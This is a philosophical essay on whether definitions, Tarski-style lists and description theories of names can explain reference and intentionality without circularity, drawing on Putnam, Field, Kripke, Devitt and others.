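# Whether definitions and descriptions can explain reference and intentionality without circularity

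## What reference and intentionality are, and what makes an explanation circular

Intentionality is the property of being about something, which thoughts, words and pictures can have. In the examples given by Speaks (2007) in *Intentionality*, the name "Saul Kripke" is about the philosopher, and a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about a city in Indiana. A curving blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the position of the needle on a fuel gauge is about the amount of petrol in the tank. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the particular thing or kind it is about, such as between "Saul Kripke" and the man, or between "gold" and the metal. A word can have intentionality without referring to anything. "Zeus" refers to nothing, but Speaks counts it as a case of intentionality because it is supposed to name a god.

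Many philosophers have explained reference through definitions or descriptions. On the best-known version, the description theory, a name refers to whatever uniquely satisfies a description that the speaker associates with it. Critics object that the words in the description must themselves refer to something, so the theory explains one case of reference by relying on others. How serious this objection is depends on what the theory's defenders set out to explain, and on what distinguishes a circular explanation from an unfinished one.

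### Aboutness, original and derived

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs, hopes and fears all have intentionality, as does an intention to go shopping, so despite its name it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. "Intensionality", with an s, is a separate concept, a logical feature of words and sentences.

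Hilary Putnam opened *Brains in a vat*, a 1981 book chapter, with a case against explaining what a picture is about by what it resembles. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam supposed that most people, on a little reflection, would say the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. A cartoonist could draw exactly the same line and depict Churchill, so the line's shape alone cannot determine what it is about. Resemblance is also unnecessary, because the printed word "Churchill" is about the man but looks nothing like him.

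The cartoonist's line plausibly depicts Churchill because the cartoonist meant it to. But an intention to depict Churchill is itself about Churchill, and this leaves unexplained how the intention comes to be about him.

Philosophers distinguish derived from original intentionality. An item has derived intentionality if it is about something because a mind interprets it that way. Pictures, signposts and words are the usual examples, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their intentionality to the mind that produces them. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that other intentional phenomena do not explain.

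The distinction helps defend Franz Brentano's 1874 claim that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, are directed at an object. Words, maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples, because they are about things but are not mental. A defender of Brentano can answer that their intentionality is derived. Speaks points out that this answer commits the defender to explaining the aboutness of language in terms of the aboutness of minds.

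Paul Grice made the best-known attempt, which has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that very intention. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in solitary thought, and that ordinary conversation often happens without such elaborate intentions. Speaks nonetheless reports widespread, though far from universal, agreement that some explanation of this general kind will work.

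If the aboutness of words rests on the aboutness of intentions and beliefs, someone can still ask what makes a belief about Churchill a belief about Churchill. Philosophers often credit Brentano with the view that nothing non-intentional could explain this. Most recent theorists disagree, and Speaks quotes Jerry Fodor's summary of their position: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Treating original intentionality as basic may be disappointing, but it isn't circular, because only explanations can be circular and this view doesn't offer one.

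### Reference and satisfaction

Satisfaction is the relation between a thing and a condition it meets, as a cat satisfies "is a cat". The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" involves both reference and satisfaction. Gross, in *(Descriptive) Externalism in semantics*, explains that "Schnee" refers to snow and that a thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white, so the sentence is true if and only if snow is white. Usage varies, however, and Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, lists "satisfaction" among the words philosophers use for referential relations and applies "reference" broadly to all of them.

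It helps to distinguish satisfaction from reference, as an example from Pepp's *Towards a Sensible Bifurcationism* shows. A woman thinks that there is exactly one cat in her garden and that it is making a lot of noise. If there is exactly one cat there, that cat uniquely satisfies the condition of being a cat in her garden. It would do so even if she were asleep and nobody had thought about the garden. Satisfaction needs only a thing and a condition, whereas reference also needs a word or a thought. Description theorists hope to explain reference in terms of satisfaction by adding that the speaker associates the condition with a name.

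### Three questions about reference

Someone asking about reference may want to know what a particular word refers to, what makes it refer to that thing, or what it is for any word to refer to anything.

What a word refers to often seems obvious. "Socrates", for example, refers to the famous philosopher. Devitt notes that "wise" is harder because it might refer to the property of wisdom, the set of wise people, or each wise person separately, and a philosopher who denies that properties exist will reject the first option.

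The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives one account of what it is for a word to refer. It describes a word's reference as its contribution to the truth or falsity of sentences. For example, "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes the sentence false because the two names stand for different men.

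The question Devitt calls central is what makes a word refer to a particular thing, or "in virtue of what" a term has its reference. *Deflationism about Reference* (Campa 2020) finds the first famous formulation of this question in Plato's *Cratylus*. David Lewis separated it from the task of describing what the symbols of a language mean, and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics." The encyclopedia entry on meaning compares the two tasks to those of an anthropologist studying table manners. She can record which acts a community counts as rude, and she can also ask what facts about the community put it under that code of manners and not some other. A complete record of the code would not answer the second question.

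An account of what reference is can leave this last question untouched. Suppose that a name's reference is whatever it contributes to the truth of sentences. Nothing in that account says why "Barack Obama" contributes Obama and not McCain. Campa's own view of reference makes the gap explicit. She is a deflationist, which means that she takes the concept of reference to be a useful logical device with no hidden nature for philosophers to discover. For each name, a sentence of the following form gives all there is to the concept:

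∀x ("a" refers to x if and only if x = a)

With "Kilimanjaro" in place of "a", the formula states that "Kilimanjaro" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Kilimanjaro. Campa says that such a formula does not explain why the name refers to the mountain. Explaining this requires facts about how people have used the name, and so a separate theory of names. Deflationists are not the only ones who need such a theory. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that names are tags, with no linguistic meaning beyond the things they stand for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) notes that her proposal still requires an explanation of what makes a name the particular tag it is.

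The two questions are not wholly independent, however. Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, argues only that the nature of a phenomenon is part of the explanation of why certain facts bring it about. His example is regicide. Thought experiments could show that whether a killing is a regicide depends on social facts, but we would not understand why until we learned that a regicide is the killing of a king, and that being a king depends on a person's relations to others. An investigator who knows this definition knows what kind of fact to look for, but she still has to find out what made the dead man a king. In the same way, a good account of what reference is might help us work out where to look for whatever connects "Kilimanjaro" to the mountain, without identifying the connection itself. Ball (2015), in *Metasemantics*, reports that the editors of the volume containing Greenberg's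 essay draw a similar distinction between what grounds the facts about meaning and what meaning is.

Some theorists use one theory to explain both how names get their referents and what reference is. Campa notes that a philosopher may begin with a causal theory of how names get their referents and then define reference as that causal relation. In that case, if the account of how names get their referents is circular, the definition of reference is circular too.

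### Restatement, circle and regress

An explanation of what makes a word refer can fail by restating the problem in new words, as when someone says that "Kyoto" refers to Kyoto because it denotes Kyoto. But describing the same thing in different words can sometimes explain it. Greenberg accepts that the stuff in a glass is water because it is H₂O, even though being water is being H₂O. This explanation is informative because the formula connects water with facts about atoms, which the word "water" does not do on its own. Replacing "refers to" with "denotes" makes no such connection.

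An explanation is circular when a theorist explains A by B and B by A. Suppose she says that "Kyoto" refers to Kyoto because speakers use the word to express thoughts about Kyoto. She then says that those thoughts are about Kyoto because people think them in words, one of which is "Kyoto". She could defend either claim alone, but together they don't explain what connects the word or the thoughts to the city.

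Circularity can be harder to see when a condition looks harmless. Pepp discusses a person who sees an object and believes that something is identical to that object. Exactly one thing satisfies this condition, but the belief cannot explain how she comes to be thinking about the object, because she must already be thinking about it to have the belief. Devitt finds a similar difficulty, the same one raised by the cartoonist's intention, in the idea that the word "this" refers to whatever the speaker intends to refer to. Even if the idea is true, he asks what makes it the case that the speaker intends to refer to that object, and he calls this "very similar to the original problem."

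A regress is an endless chain in which each word's reference depends on that of other words. In Devitt's example, if "tiger" refers to tigers because of what "striped" and "carnivorous" refer to, then the reference of those words needs explaining too, and explaining it with further descriptions introduces more words that need the same treatment. Explaining "tiger" through "striped" is legitimate as a partial explanation, but adding more descriptions can never complete it. Devitt concludes that some words must relate to the world directly, and causal accounts of reference are attempts to explain how.

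Dictionaries are full of circular definitions. If a dictionary has a finite number of entries and defines every word used in its definitions, a reader who keeps looking up the defining words must eventually return to one she has already seen. Suppose "large" is defined as "big" and "big" is defined as "large". A reader who knows either word can learn the other, and a reader who knows neither can ask a friend to point at something large, such as an elephant. Nobody minds these circles, because dictionaries are for people who already know other words or have other ways to find out what a word means. They aren't meant to explain how any word came to be about anything.

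A theory of what makes words refer cannot rely on such a reader, because it must also explain how the reader understands what "big" is about. In a language with only two words, "blick" and "dax", each might be defined only as the other. Those definitions would guarantee that if either word refers to something, the other refers to the same thing. But they would not determine whether the words refer to tigers or teaspoons, or to anything at all. A whole language has far more structure, and some philosophers, called global descriptivists, hold that all its words taken together refer to whatever makes our total theory of the world true. This proposal needs a separate argument, because adding words to the circle does not by itself connect it to anything outside.

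Pepp sets out the logical assumptions behind the usual verdict on such explanations. She assumes that "in virtue of" runs one way, so if someone thinks about a cat because the cat has a certain property, then being thought about can't be why the cat has that property. She also assumes that no fact holds in virtue of itself and that chains of explanation end somewhere. A circle violates the first assumption, a pure restatement the second, and an endless regress the third. Pepp adds that these assumptions are common but open to challenge. A philosopher who gave up the one-way rule could allow two facts to explain each other, but would still have to say why "blick" and "dax" are about tigers and not teaspoons.

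## Definitions that list what each word refers to

Defining "blick" as "dax" only connects one word to another. An obvious way to avoid this is to pair each word with a thing. We could write down that "Ada" refers to Ada, that "Etna" refers to Etna, and so on for every name in a language. The resulting list is finite and doesn't define any name by means of other names.

The logician Alfred Tarski used lists of this kind in his definition of truth in the 1930s. Many scientifically minded philosophers at the time thought that truth and reference had no place in a scientific account of the world, until Tarski's work changed their minds. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argued that it should have only partly reassured them, because Tarski had explained truth in terms of reference but left reference itself unexplained.

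### How Tarski defines truth

A simple language might have three names, "Ada", "Ben" and "Etna", and two predicates, "sleeps" and "is Sicilian". Ada and Ben are people, and Etna is the volcano in Sicily. A name followed by a predicate makes a sentence. Speakers can also put "it is not the case that" in front of a sentence, or join two sentences with "and". These rules allow infinitely many sentences, so nobody could define truth for this language by listing the true ones.

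Tarski's method is to work out the truth of a sentence from its parts. Three rules are enough for this language:

- A name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the thing that the name refers to satisfies the predicate.
- "It is not the case that S" is true if and only if S is not true.
- "S and T" is true if and only if S is true and T is true.

These rules use the words "refers to" and "satisfies", which stand for relations between language and the world. Tarski's policy was to use no concept of this kind unless he could first reduce it to other concepts. For a small language, two lists do this. The list for names, which logicians call a denotation clause, is:

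n refers to x if and only if
(n is "Ada" and x is Ada) or
(n is "Ben" and x is Ben) or
(n is "Etna" and x is Etna).

The list for predicates is:

x satisfies P if and only if
(P is "sleeps" and x sleeps) or
(P is "is Sicilian" and x is Sicilian).

The sentence "Etna is Sicilian" is true if and only if the thing that "Etna" refers to satisfies "is Sicilian". According to the list for names, "Etna" refers to Etna. According to the list for predicates, Etna satisfies "is Sicilian" if and only if Etna is Sicilian. So "Etna is Sicilian" is true if and only if Etna is Sicilian. Tarski required a definition of truth to yield a result of this form for every sentence of the language.

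Satisfaction matters more when a language contains a word like "everything". Checking the three names can't settle whether "everything sleeps" is true, because a baker in Palermo might be awake and have no name in the language. Tarski solves this with the formula "x sleeps", where x is a variable. The formula is neither true nor false, but each thing either satisfies it or doesn't. "Everything sleeps" is true if and only if every thing satisfies "x sleeps", whether or not it has a name.

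Formulas with several variables, such as "x₁ loves x₂", need several things at once. Tarski therefore lets infinite sequences of things satisfy formulas, with the first thing going to x₁, the second to x₂ and so on. A sequence satisfies "x₁ loves x₂" if its first member loves its second. The rule for "every" is:

s satisfies "for every xₖ, A" if and only if every sequence that differs from s at most in its k-th place satisfies A.

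A complete sentence has no variables left open, so either all sequences satisfy it or none do. It is true if they all do.

Putnam (1978), in *Meaning and the Moral Sciences*, explains that Tarski's definition makes it possible to remove the word "true" from general claims, which the simpler idea of disquotation does not. To disquote is to replace "'Snow is white' is true" with "Snow is white". This works for one sentence at a time, but not for a ​general claim such as that whenever the premises of a certain form of inference are both true, the conclusion is true as well.

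### The comparison with valence

Field accepts the rules, which show how the truth of a sentence depends on the reference of its names and on what satisfies its predicates. He thinks this is an important result, but he objects to the lists, which he compares with a table of valences.

The valence of a chemical element is a whole number that helps chemists work out which elements combine and in what proportions. Potassium has a valence of +1 and sulphur has a valence of −2, so two atoms of potassium combine with one of sulphur. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have offered the following definition, with an entry for each element:

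The valence of an element is n if and only if (the element is sulphur and n = −2) or (the element is potassium and n = +1) or …

This definition has the right extension, meaning that it assigns the right number to every element. But it doesn't explain why potassium has a valence of +1. Scientists explained that early in the twentieth century by showing how an element's valence depends on the structure of its atoms.

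Field wrote as a physicalist, someone who holds that physical facts can in principle explain all other facts, including facts about what words refer to. He argues that if every attempt to explain valence through atoms had failed, scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, even if they had written out the table of valences. He adds that if lists were enough, physicalists could accept witchcraft, as long as witches cast only a finite number of spells. They could define "casts a spell on" by listing each witch with her victim.

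Tarski's definition of truth is less trivial than a table of valences, but Field argues that only its rules make it interesting. Chemists assign valences to groups of atoms as well as to elements. Rules for calculating a group's valence from the valences of its elements would be informative, and adding the table would not make them more informative. Tarski's definition likewise combines rules with lists of what each word refers to.

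### Testing the list

Suppose Ada gets a dog and names him Bruno. The rules still work, because they cover any name. But the list has no entry for "Bruno", so by Tarski's definition the name refers to nothing, and "Bruno sleeps" is not true even when the dog is asleep. A theorist can add an entry pairing "Bruno" with Bruno. To do so, she has to know that Ada uses the name for the dog, and she could not have learned from the old list that she should look for a fact of that kind.

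Ambiguous names are also a problem, because if two people are called Ada, no single entry for "Ada" will be right for every conversation. Field prefers to apply the rules to particular utterances, so that an utterance of "Ada sleeps" is true if and only if the person the speaker is referring to sleeps. He leaves it to a separate theory to explain why different speakers refer to different Adas.

A defender of Tarski could say that adding a name to a language creates a new language, which needs its own definition. Putnam stresses that Tarski defines truth and reference for only one language at a time. But then the definitions of "refers" for English and German are two different lists, and neither explains what makes both of them lists of what words refer to. Field points out that such definitions can't even make sense of the statement that "glub" refers to different things in different languages.

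Pruss (2009) argues in *What's wrong with Tarski's definition of application?* that this kind of definition is circular in a hidden way. The list for the toy language is complete, but a list for English would end in an ellipsis, and a reader needs a rule for continuing it. Pruss compares a definition on which something is in pain if it is human and its C-fibres are firing, or if it is a Martian and its "subfrontal oscillator" has a low frequency, and so on. No entry contains the word "pain", but to write the next one, somebody must already have the concept of pain, because she has to find another kind of creature that feels pain and work out what realises pain in it.

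Pruss accepts that a grammatical rule can produce the entries for English, since the theorist only has to quote each predicate and then use it. But the rule doesn't work for every possible language. He imagines creatures that communicate by dancing, indicating a subject by the pattern of the dance and a predicate by its speed. Before writing a list for their language, a theorist would have to know which movements count as applying a predicate to a thing, which is the relation the list was supposed to define.

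Field noticed that choosing translations raises a similar issue. A theorist who writes a list for German in English should pair "Deutschland" with Germany and not with Bertrand Russell, because "Deutschland" and "Germany" refer to the same thing. He didn't treat this as an obvious objection to Tarski, since the theorist relies on sameness of reference only when choosing her entries, and the finished definition doesn't mention it. That is a fair defence against a charge of formal circularity, but she must still know what the German words refer to before she can write the list.

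Another test is to leave the vocabulary alone and change how people use it. Suppose that speakers had always used "Etna" for Vesuvius, the volcano near Naples. The name would then have referred to Vesuvius, and "Etna is Sicilian" would have been false. But if we put "Etna" and Vesuvius into the list, we get:

("Etna" is "Ada" and Vesuvius is Ada) or
("Etna" is "Ben" and Vesuvius is Ben) or
("Etna" is "Etna" and Vesuvius is Etna).

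All three alternatives are false, and they would still be false if everyone used "Etna" for Vesuvius, because the two would still be different volcanoes. If the list correctly defined reference, the way people use a name would make no difference to what it refers to. Field mentions a similar case in passing, in which people use "Germany" to denote France. The problem is arguably worse for reference than for valence, because people could easily have used a familiar name for something else, whereas potassium could hardly have had a different valence and still been potassium.

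Tarski's defender can again reply that these speakers would have had a different language, in which "Etna" refers to Vesuvius. This reply keeps the list correct as a description of the original language, but it doesn't explain why the actual speakers have that language and not the other. David Lewis warned against confusing that question with the task of describing a language.

### Relabelling and reduction

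Suppose someone says, "Let R be the relation between a word and what it refers to," and then claims that "Ada" refers to Ada because "Ada" bears R to Ada. This has the same fault as the list, and the objection to both runs as follows:

1. To explain why "Ada" refers to Ada, a theorist must give a fact that makes the name refer to her and not to Ben.
2. That fact must not depend on the fact that "Ada" refers to Ada.
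3. "Ada" bears R to Ada only because "Ada" refers to Ada, since that is how the theorist introduced R.
4. The list pairs "Ada" with Ada only because the theorist already took "Ada" to refer to Ada, and it contains no other fact that connects them.
5. Therefore neither R nor the list explains why "Ada" refers to Ada.

This objection does not depend on physicalism. Hoffmann, in *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, reconstructs Field's argument from the assumptions that physical concepts are the most basic and that a definition must use concepts more basic than the one it defines. Someone who thought that immaterial souls connect words to things would reject the first assumption but could still object to R, since its definition doesn't mention souls either.

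"Water is H₂O" reduces water to something else, even though it also gives a familiar thing another name. Chemists can identify H₂O without relying on the word "water". They can burn hydrogen in oxygen and check whether the product is water, so the claim could have turned out to be false. The claim also covers samples that nobody has examined, so if the ice on a comet consists of H₂O, it is frozen water. No comparable check is possible for R, because the only way to find out whether "Bruno" bears R to the dog is to find out whether "Bruno" refers to him.

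An approximate reduction can pass this test. Field notes that even valence reduces only approximately to physics, and he allows that truth may too. Naming a relation before understanding it isn't always a mistake either. Biologists could speak of a gene for haemophilia before they knew its chemistry, and Field credits the search for underlying physical differences with much fruitful research in genetics. Similarly, "R" could be a useful name for whatever connects words to things, as long as nobody mistakes the name for an account of the connection.

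### Whether each word needs its own explanation

In *Physicalism and primitive denotation*, McDowell (1978) replied to Field, and Donald Davidson independently developed a similar answer. According to Hoffmann, both accept some form of physicalism but deny that it requires a physical account of what each word refers to. They regard sentences or whole languages, not single words, as the primary bearers of meaning. On this view, theorists assign referents to names only to work out the truth conditions of sentences. Davidson wrote that reference "plays no essential role in explaining the relation between language and reality".

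In a discussion of McDowell, Sainsbury gives a test for whether a theory of truth is good enough for interpreting people. If the theory implies that a sentence is true if and only if p, then someone who utters the sentence should be saying that p. Suppose a visitor pairs "Etna" with Vesuvius. Her theory implies that people who say "Etna is Sicilian" are saying that Vesuvius is Sicilian. This makes little sense if they know their geography and are pointing at the mountain above Catania, so she should change the entry. If they had been using the name for Vesuvius, her original entry would have been right. The reply therefore accounts for changes in use much better than the list alone, because what speakers do now helps determine which list is correct.

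Hoffmann accepts that words may have meaning only through their role in sentences or languages, but denies that this makes reference a mere theoretical device. Reference could help explain the truth of sentences and still have an explanation of its own, just as atoms explain some properties of visible objects while smaller particles explain some properties of atoms.

Even if McDowell is right about single words, the reply has another gap. Whether a theory is good enough for interpretation depends on what speakers say with their sentences, and saying that Etna is Sicilian is already saying something about Etna. An account of reference that stops here has moved the problem from names to sentences. Hoffmann defends Tarski differently, by treating truth, reference and meaning as interdependent and adopting a form of physicalism that doesn't demand reductions. This may be the right way to understand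 how the three concepts fit together, but it doesn't explain why a community's sounds have any meaning.

### Whether there is anything to explain

Deflationists like Campa hold that the sentence "'Ada' refers to Ada" is trivially true and that there is no deep relation behind it to explain. Field later became a deflationist and abandoned his objection to Tarski.

In 1972, however, he argued against a view of this kind, which he suspected W. V. Quine would hold. On this view, trivial sentences make "true" and "refers" clear enough, and anyone who asks for more has forgotten that we are on Neurath's boat. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea because they can never put into dock. Asking what connects words to the world would, on this view, be like asking to put into dock.

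Field replied that he was not trying to step outside our scientific theories. He argued that those theories themselves make a non-physical connection between words and things very surprising. If reference turned out to have no physical explanation, physicalists would therefore have to stop talking about reference, however clear the word seemed. "Gene" and "valence" were also clear before anyone reduced them to physical terms, and the reductions showed that they were compatible with physicalism.

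Deflationism also has trouble with words the speaker doesn't already understand. "'Ada' refers to Ada" is trivial to someone who uses the name, but an English speaker can't learn from a similar triviality what "Deutschland" refers to, or why "Bertrand Russell" would be a bad translation of it. To explain that, a deflationist needs facts about how German speakers use the word. *Truth* (Horwich 1998), which defends a deflationary theory called minimalism, accepts that the theory requires a theory of meaning based on use.

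If deflationists are right, philosophers can stop looking for the hidden nature of reference. They still have to explain why people who say "Etna" are talking about one volcano and not another, although they may call this a question about use. Describing this use as "using the name to talk about Etna" would make the explanation circular again.

### What Tarski was trying to do

One can also defend Tarski by denying that he set out to explain how words get their referents. He was mainly interested in the formal languages of mathematics and logic. Logicians had been relying on an undefined notion of truth, even though careless use of it leads to contradictions, as with the sentence "This sentence is false". Tarski showed how to define truth for many formal languages with ordinary mathematical tools and without contradiction.

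Lists suit a logician who wants to know whether several sentences could all be true together. She can choose an interpretation, which assigns things to the names and sets of things to the predicates. If she decides that "a" will stand for the number 7, her decision explains why it does. Field agrees that the rules are what logicians need for this kind of work, and that replacing the word "refers" with a list brings no advantage.

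He also concedes that Tarski put little stress on reduction when presenting his theory. But Tarski sometimes claimed more. He wrote that without definitions of semantic concepts, it would be difficult to reconcile semantics with physicalism, and he declared that his definitions had "completely solved" the problem of giving semantics a scientific basis. The historical defence is convincing for his mathematical work but not for these remarks, because nobody settled what "Etna" refers to by choosing an interpretation for a formal language.

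Field suspects that the lists seemed reasonable in the 1930s because the only alternative, Bertrand Russell's theory, was hard to believe. Russell held that most names refer by way of descriptions. On this theory, "Cicero" might refer to Cicero because speakers connect it with "the denouncer of Catiline".

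## Description theories: circles among names and the regress of descriptions

A Tarski-style list pairs "Cicero" with Cicero without giving a reason for the pairing. The description theory gives one. If speakers associate "Cicero" with "the man who first denounced Catiline in public", the name refers to Cicero because he alone satisfies that description. If they had associated it with "the conqueror of Gaul", it would have referred to Julius Caesar. So the theory, unlike the list, can explain how a change in what speakers do would change what a name refers to.

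Philosophers also liked the theory because it explains how identity statements can be informative. The ancient Greeks called one bright object in the evening sky "Hesperus" and another in the morning sky "Phosphorus", and both were the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports an astronomical discovery, whereas "Hesperus is Hesperus" is uninformative. As Devitt explains, this difference is puzzling if a name only stands for its bearer. It is easy to understand if "Hesperus" abbreviates "the star that rises in the evening" and "Phosphorus" abbreviates "the star that rises in the morning".

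The theory leaves open what makes a description pick out one thing and not another. Devitt thinks it still makes progress, since philosophers needed an account of descriptions anyway. But it makes progress only if the description can pick out Cicero without relying on the name "Cicero".

### One description or many

Different speakers associate different descriptions with a name, and some of what they believe about its bearer is false. In the late 1950s, John Searle and Peter Strawson therefore proposed a looser version of the theory, in which a cluster of descriptions determines the referent. Saul Kripke compares this to a vote in *Naming and Necessity*, his lectures from 1970. A speaker may believe that Aristotle studied with Plato, taught Alexander the Great and wrote certain books. Each of these properties counts as a vote for whatever has it. The name refers to the one thing that gets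 most of the votes, or to nothing if there is no single winner. Some properties can carry more weight than others, and a trivial one may carry none.

A description theorist can claim that the cluster gives the meaning of a name, or only that it settles what the name refers to. Kripke illustrates the difference with a measuring stick. Suppose someone decides that "one metre" will stand for the length of a certain stick. She can say that heating the stick would have made it longer than a metre, so "one metre" does not mean "the length of this stick, whatever that is". But the description still settles which length "one metre" refers to. Objections about circularity apply even to the weaker claim, because it also uses descriptions to explain what a name refers to.

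Kripke accepts that descriptions sometimes do this. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a series of murders. If the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he used the name for whichever planet was causing certain irregularities in the orbits of others. Neither description depends on the name it introduces, since the police already had the word "murder" and Leverrier already had "planet" and "orbit".

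### Kripke's noncircularity condition

Kripke introduces his condition after discussing Moses and Jonah. A historian might believe that Moses existed but did almost nothing the Bible says he did. A description theorist could then fall back on "the man the Bible says led the Israelites out of Egypt", which Moses could satisfy even if the story were false. But the biblical authors could say something about Moses only if they were referring to him. This description therefore explains our reference to Moses by theirs, which also needs explaining.

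Kripke therefore requires that the properties in the vote not involve the notion of reference in a way that is "ultimately impossible to eliminate". The word "ultimately" allows a description to mention somebody else's reference, as long as a further explanation removes the mention. The biblical description would pass if someone could explain whom the biblical writers were referring to without relying on our use of "Moses".

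William Kneale's theory of names seems circular. He observed that telling someone that the most famous Greek philosopher was called "Socrates" can be informative, but telling him that Socrates was called "Socrates" is trivial. He concluded that the name means "the individual called 'Socrates'". Kripke replies that it is just as trivial to say that horses are called "horses", yet nobody concludes that "horse" means "thing called a 'horse'". Even people who have no idea what a quark is can work out that quarks are called "quarks".

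Whatever its merits as an account of meaning, Kneale's description cannot explain whom a speaker refers to by "Socrates" if it means the person she herself calls "Socrates", because calling him that is already referring to him. Kripke imagines someone who resolves to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk". He could keep this resolution without referring to anyone.

Kneale actually wrote "was called", and Kripke acknowledges that this makes a difference. A speaker could decide to use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name without creating a circle. But then it would no longer be trifling to say that Socrates was called "Socrates", because the Greeks might have called him something else, just as the prophet Isaiah would not have recognised the name "Isaiah". So Kneale cannot keep both the trivial truth that inspired his theory and a description that identifies someone.

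Searle too thought that "called N" does not adequately explain what makes a name refer. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, points out that Searle later let ignorant speakers use such descriptions, provided that they could defer to others who knew something more substantial. Without that proviso, the descriptions are suspiciously easy to come by. Raatikainen imagines Jack, who speaks only English and associates every French name he meets with "the thing to which this name refers". Jack would at once be competent with all the names in French. Perhaps he can use them to refer to their bearers, but only because French speakers already do.

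### Names that depend on each other

Suppose Ben is asked who Cicero was and answers, "The man who denounced Catiline." Asked who Catiline was, he answers, "The man Cicero denounced." Kripke notes that these answers together identify only a pair of people, one of whom denounced the other. If we replace the names with x and y, all that Ben has told us is:

x denounced y.

Cicero and Catiline fit this, but so do Demosthenes and Philip of Macedon. Devitt concludes that, on the description theory, both of Ben's names refer to nothing.

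This circle is less empty than the one between "blick" and "dax". If there had been only one denunciation in history, Ben's answers would have fitted exactly one pair of men, and he could have identified both at once, just as two equations can fix two unknowns that neither could fix alone. Adding where and when the denunciation took place might have the same effect. A description theorist can therefore sometimes repair a circle between names by treating them all as unknowns. But the repair depends on "denounced", whose reference Ben has taken for granted. An instruction to use "blick" for whatever "dax" refers to contains no other word that could help.

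"The man who discovered the theory of relativity" seems like a better description, because it is true only of Einstein and a physicist can explain the theory without mentioning him. But Kripke observes that many people can only say that the theory of relativity is Einstein's theory. Their account is circular, because they identify Einstein by the theory and the theory by Einstein. The same problem can arise with Darwin and natural selection. One of Kripke's students suggested that these people could rely on an encyclopedia to specify the theory. This would break the circle, but Kripke doubts that anyone's ability to talk about Einstein depends on it, since people could have referred to him even if nobody had ever written an encyclopedia.

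Someone who knows only that Einstein discovered relativity can correctly answer both "Who is Einstein?" and "Who discovered relativity?" Kripke finds this strange because the two answers depend on each other, but he accepts that people talk this way. Like entries in a circular dictionary, such answers are useful to people who already use at least one of the expressions to refer to something.

Descriptions can also be circular across a whole community. A description theorist might propose that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof that arithmetic is incomplete, which allows for the possibility that the logician Kurt Gödel did not prove it. But people attribute the proof by saying "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and this attributes it to Gödel only if "Gödel" already refers to him. Kripke argues that if everyone used the proposed description,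 they would all be attributing the proof to whomever they attribute it to. Someone must have another way of identifying Gödel, such as having met him, as some people at Princeton had when Kripke was lecturing there.

### Borrowing a reference from someone else

Strawson had suggested in a footnote that one speaker could rely on another, since a speaker's description of a thing may mention somebody else's reference to it, though not her own. In Devitt's example, Martha associates "Einstein" with "the person Joe referred to yesterday by 'Einstein'". If Joe can identify Einstein, Martha refers to Einstein too, however little she knows about physics.

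Suppose that Joe has borrowed the name from Harry, and that Harry uses it for the physicist who published the special theory of relativity in 1905. Harry can explain the theory without mentioning Einstein. We can write ref(Martha) for the person Martha refers to by the name, and similarly for the others:

ref(Martha) = ref(Joe)
ref(Joe) = ref(Harry)
ref(Harry) = the physicist who published the special theory of relativity in 1905.

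Working upwards from the last line gives Einstein for all three speakers. The mentions of reference in the first two lines are harmless, because they disappear when we substitute Harry's description. But suppose that Harry is no better informed than the others and means by "Einstein" whoever Martha means:

ref(Martha) = ref(Joe)
ref(Joe) = ref(Harry)
ref(Harry) = ref(Martha).

These lines guarantee that if any of the three refers to someone, they all refer to the same person. But the lines are true whether that person is Einstein or Darwin. Each speaker has followed Strawson's rule, since none of them has mentioned their own reference, but together they refer to nobody.

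Devitt's "yesterday" offers some protection against circles. If each speaker borrows from a particular earlier use of the name, the chain keeps going back in time and cannot return to its starting point. People have not always talked, so the chain must end at a first use, and borrowing cannot explain what that use referred to. A description theorist therefore has to find a speaker like Harry, or someone who named the baby Albert.

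This also affects how much Kripke's own examples prove. He describes people who know only that Richard Feynman is some physicist and yet refer to him by name. Pepp points out that these people may also believe that most uses of the name they have come across refer to a single person. Feynman is that person, so this belief could explain how they refer to him, unless the other uses depend on the same kind of belief in a way that eventually leads back to these people's own uses of the name. Pepp thinks Kripke's example leaves open whether they do.

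Even when a chain has a proper end, a description theorist needs speakers to describe their lenders correctly. Kripke imagines a man who learned "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator. The man later believes that he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a notorious German spy. If he refers to whoever Jones calls "Cicero", he is now talking about the spy. Kripke thinks he is still talking about the orator, because reference depends on where he actually got the name. On Kripke's view and Devitt's, borrowers don't need to remember their lenders.

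Replacing descriptions of lenders with causal links removes the burden on speakers' memories, but a theory of borrowing is still incomplete without an account of where the chain ends. Devitt calls his account a theory of grounding. Bianchi (2020), in *Reference and Causal Chains*, quotes his explanation that borrowing lets people benefit from the groundings of others, while grounding explains how names are ultimately linked to objects.

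In *The semantics of singular terms* (1976), Brian Loar criticised causal accounts and offered a new description theory. Devitt replied in *Brian Loar on singular terms* (1980) that the theory appeared to violate Kripke's noncircularity condition. He added that a version that met the condition would probably fail for speakers who know too little, or are mistaken, about a name's bearer.

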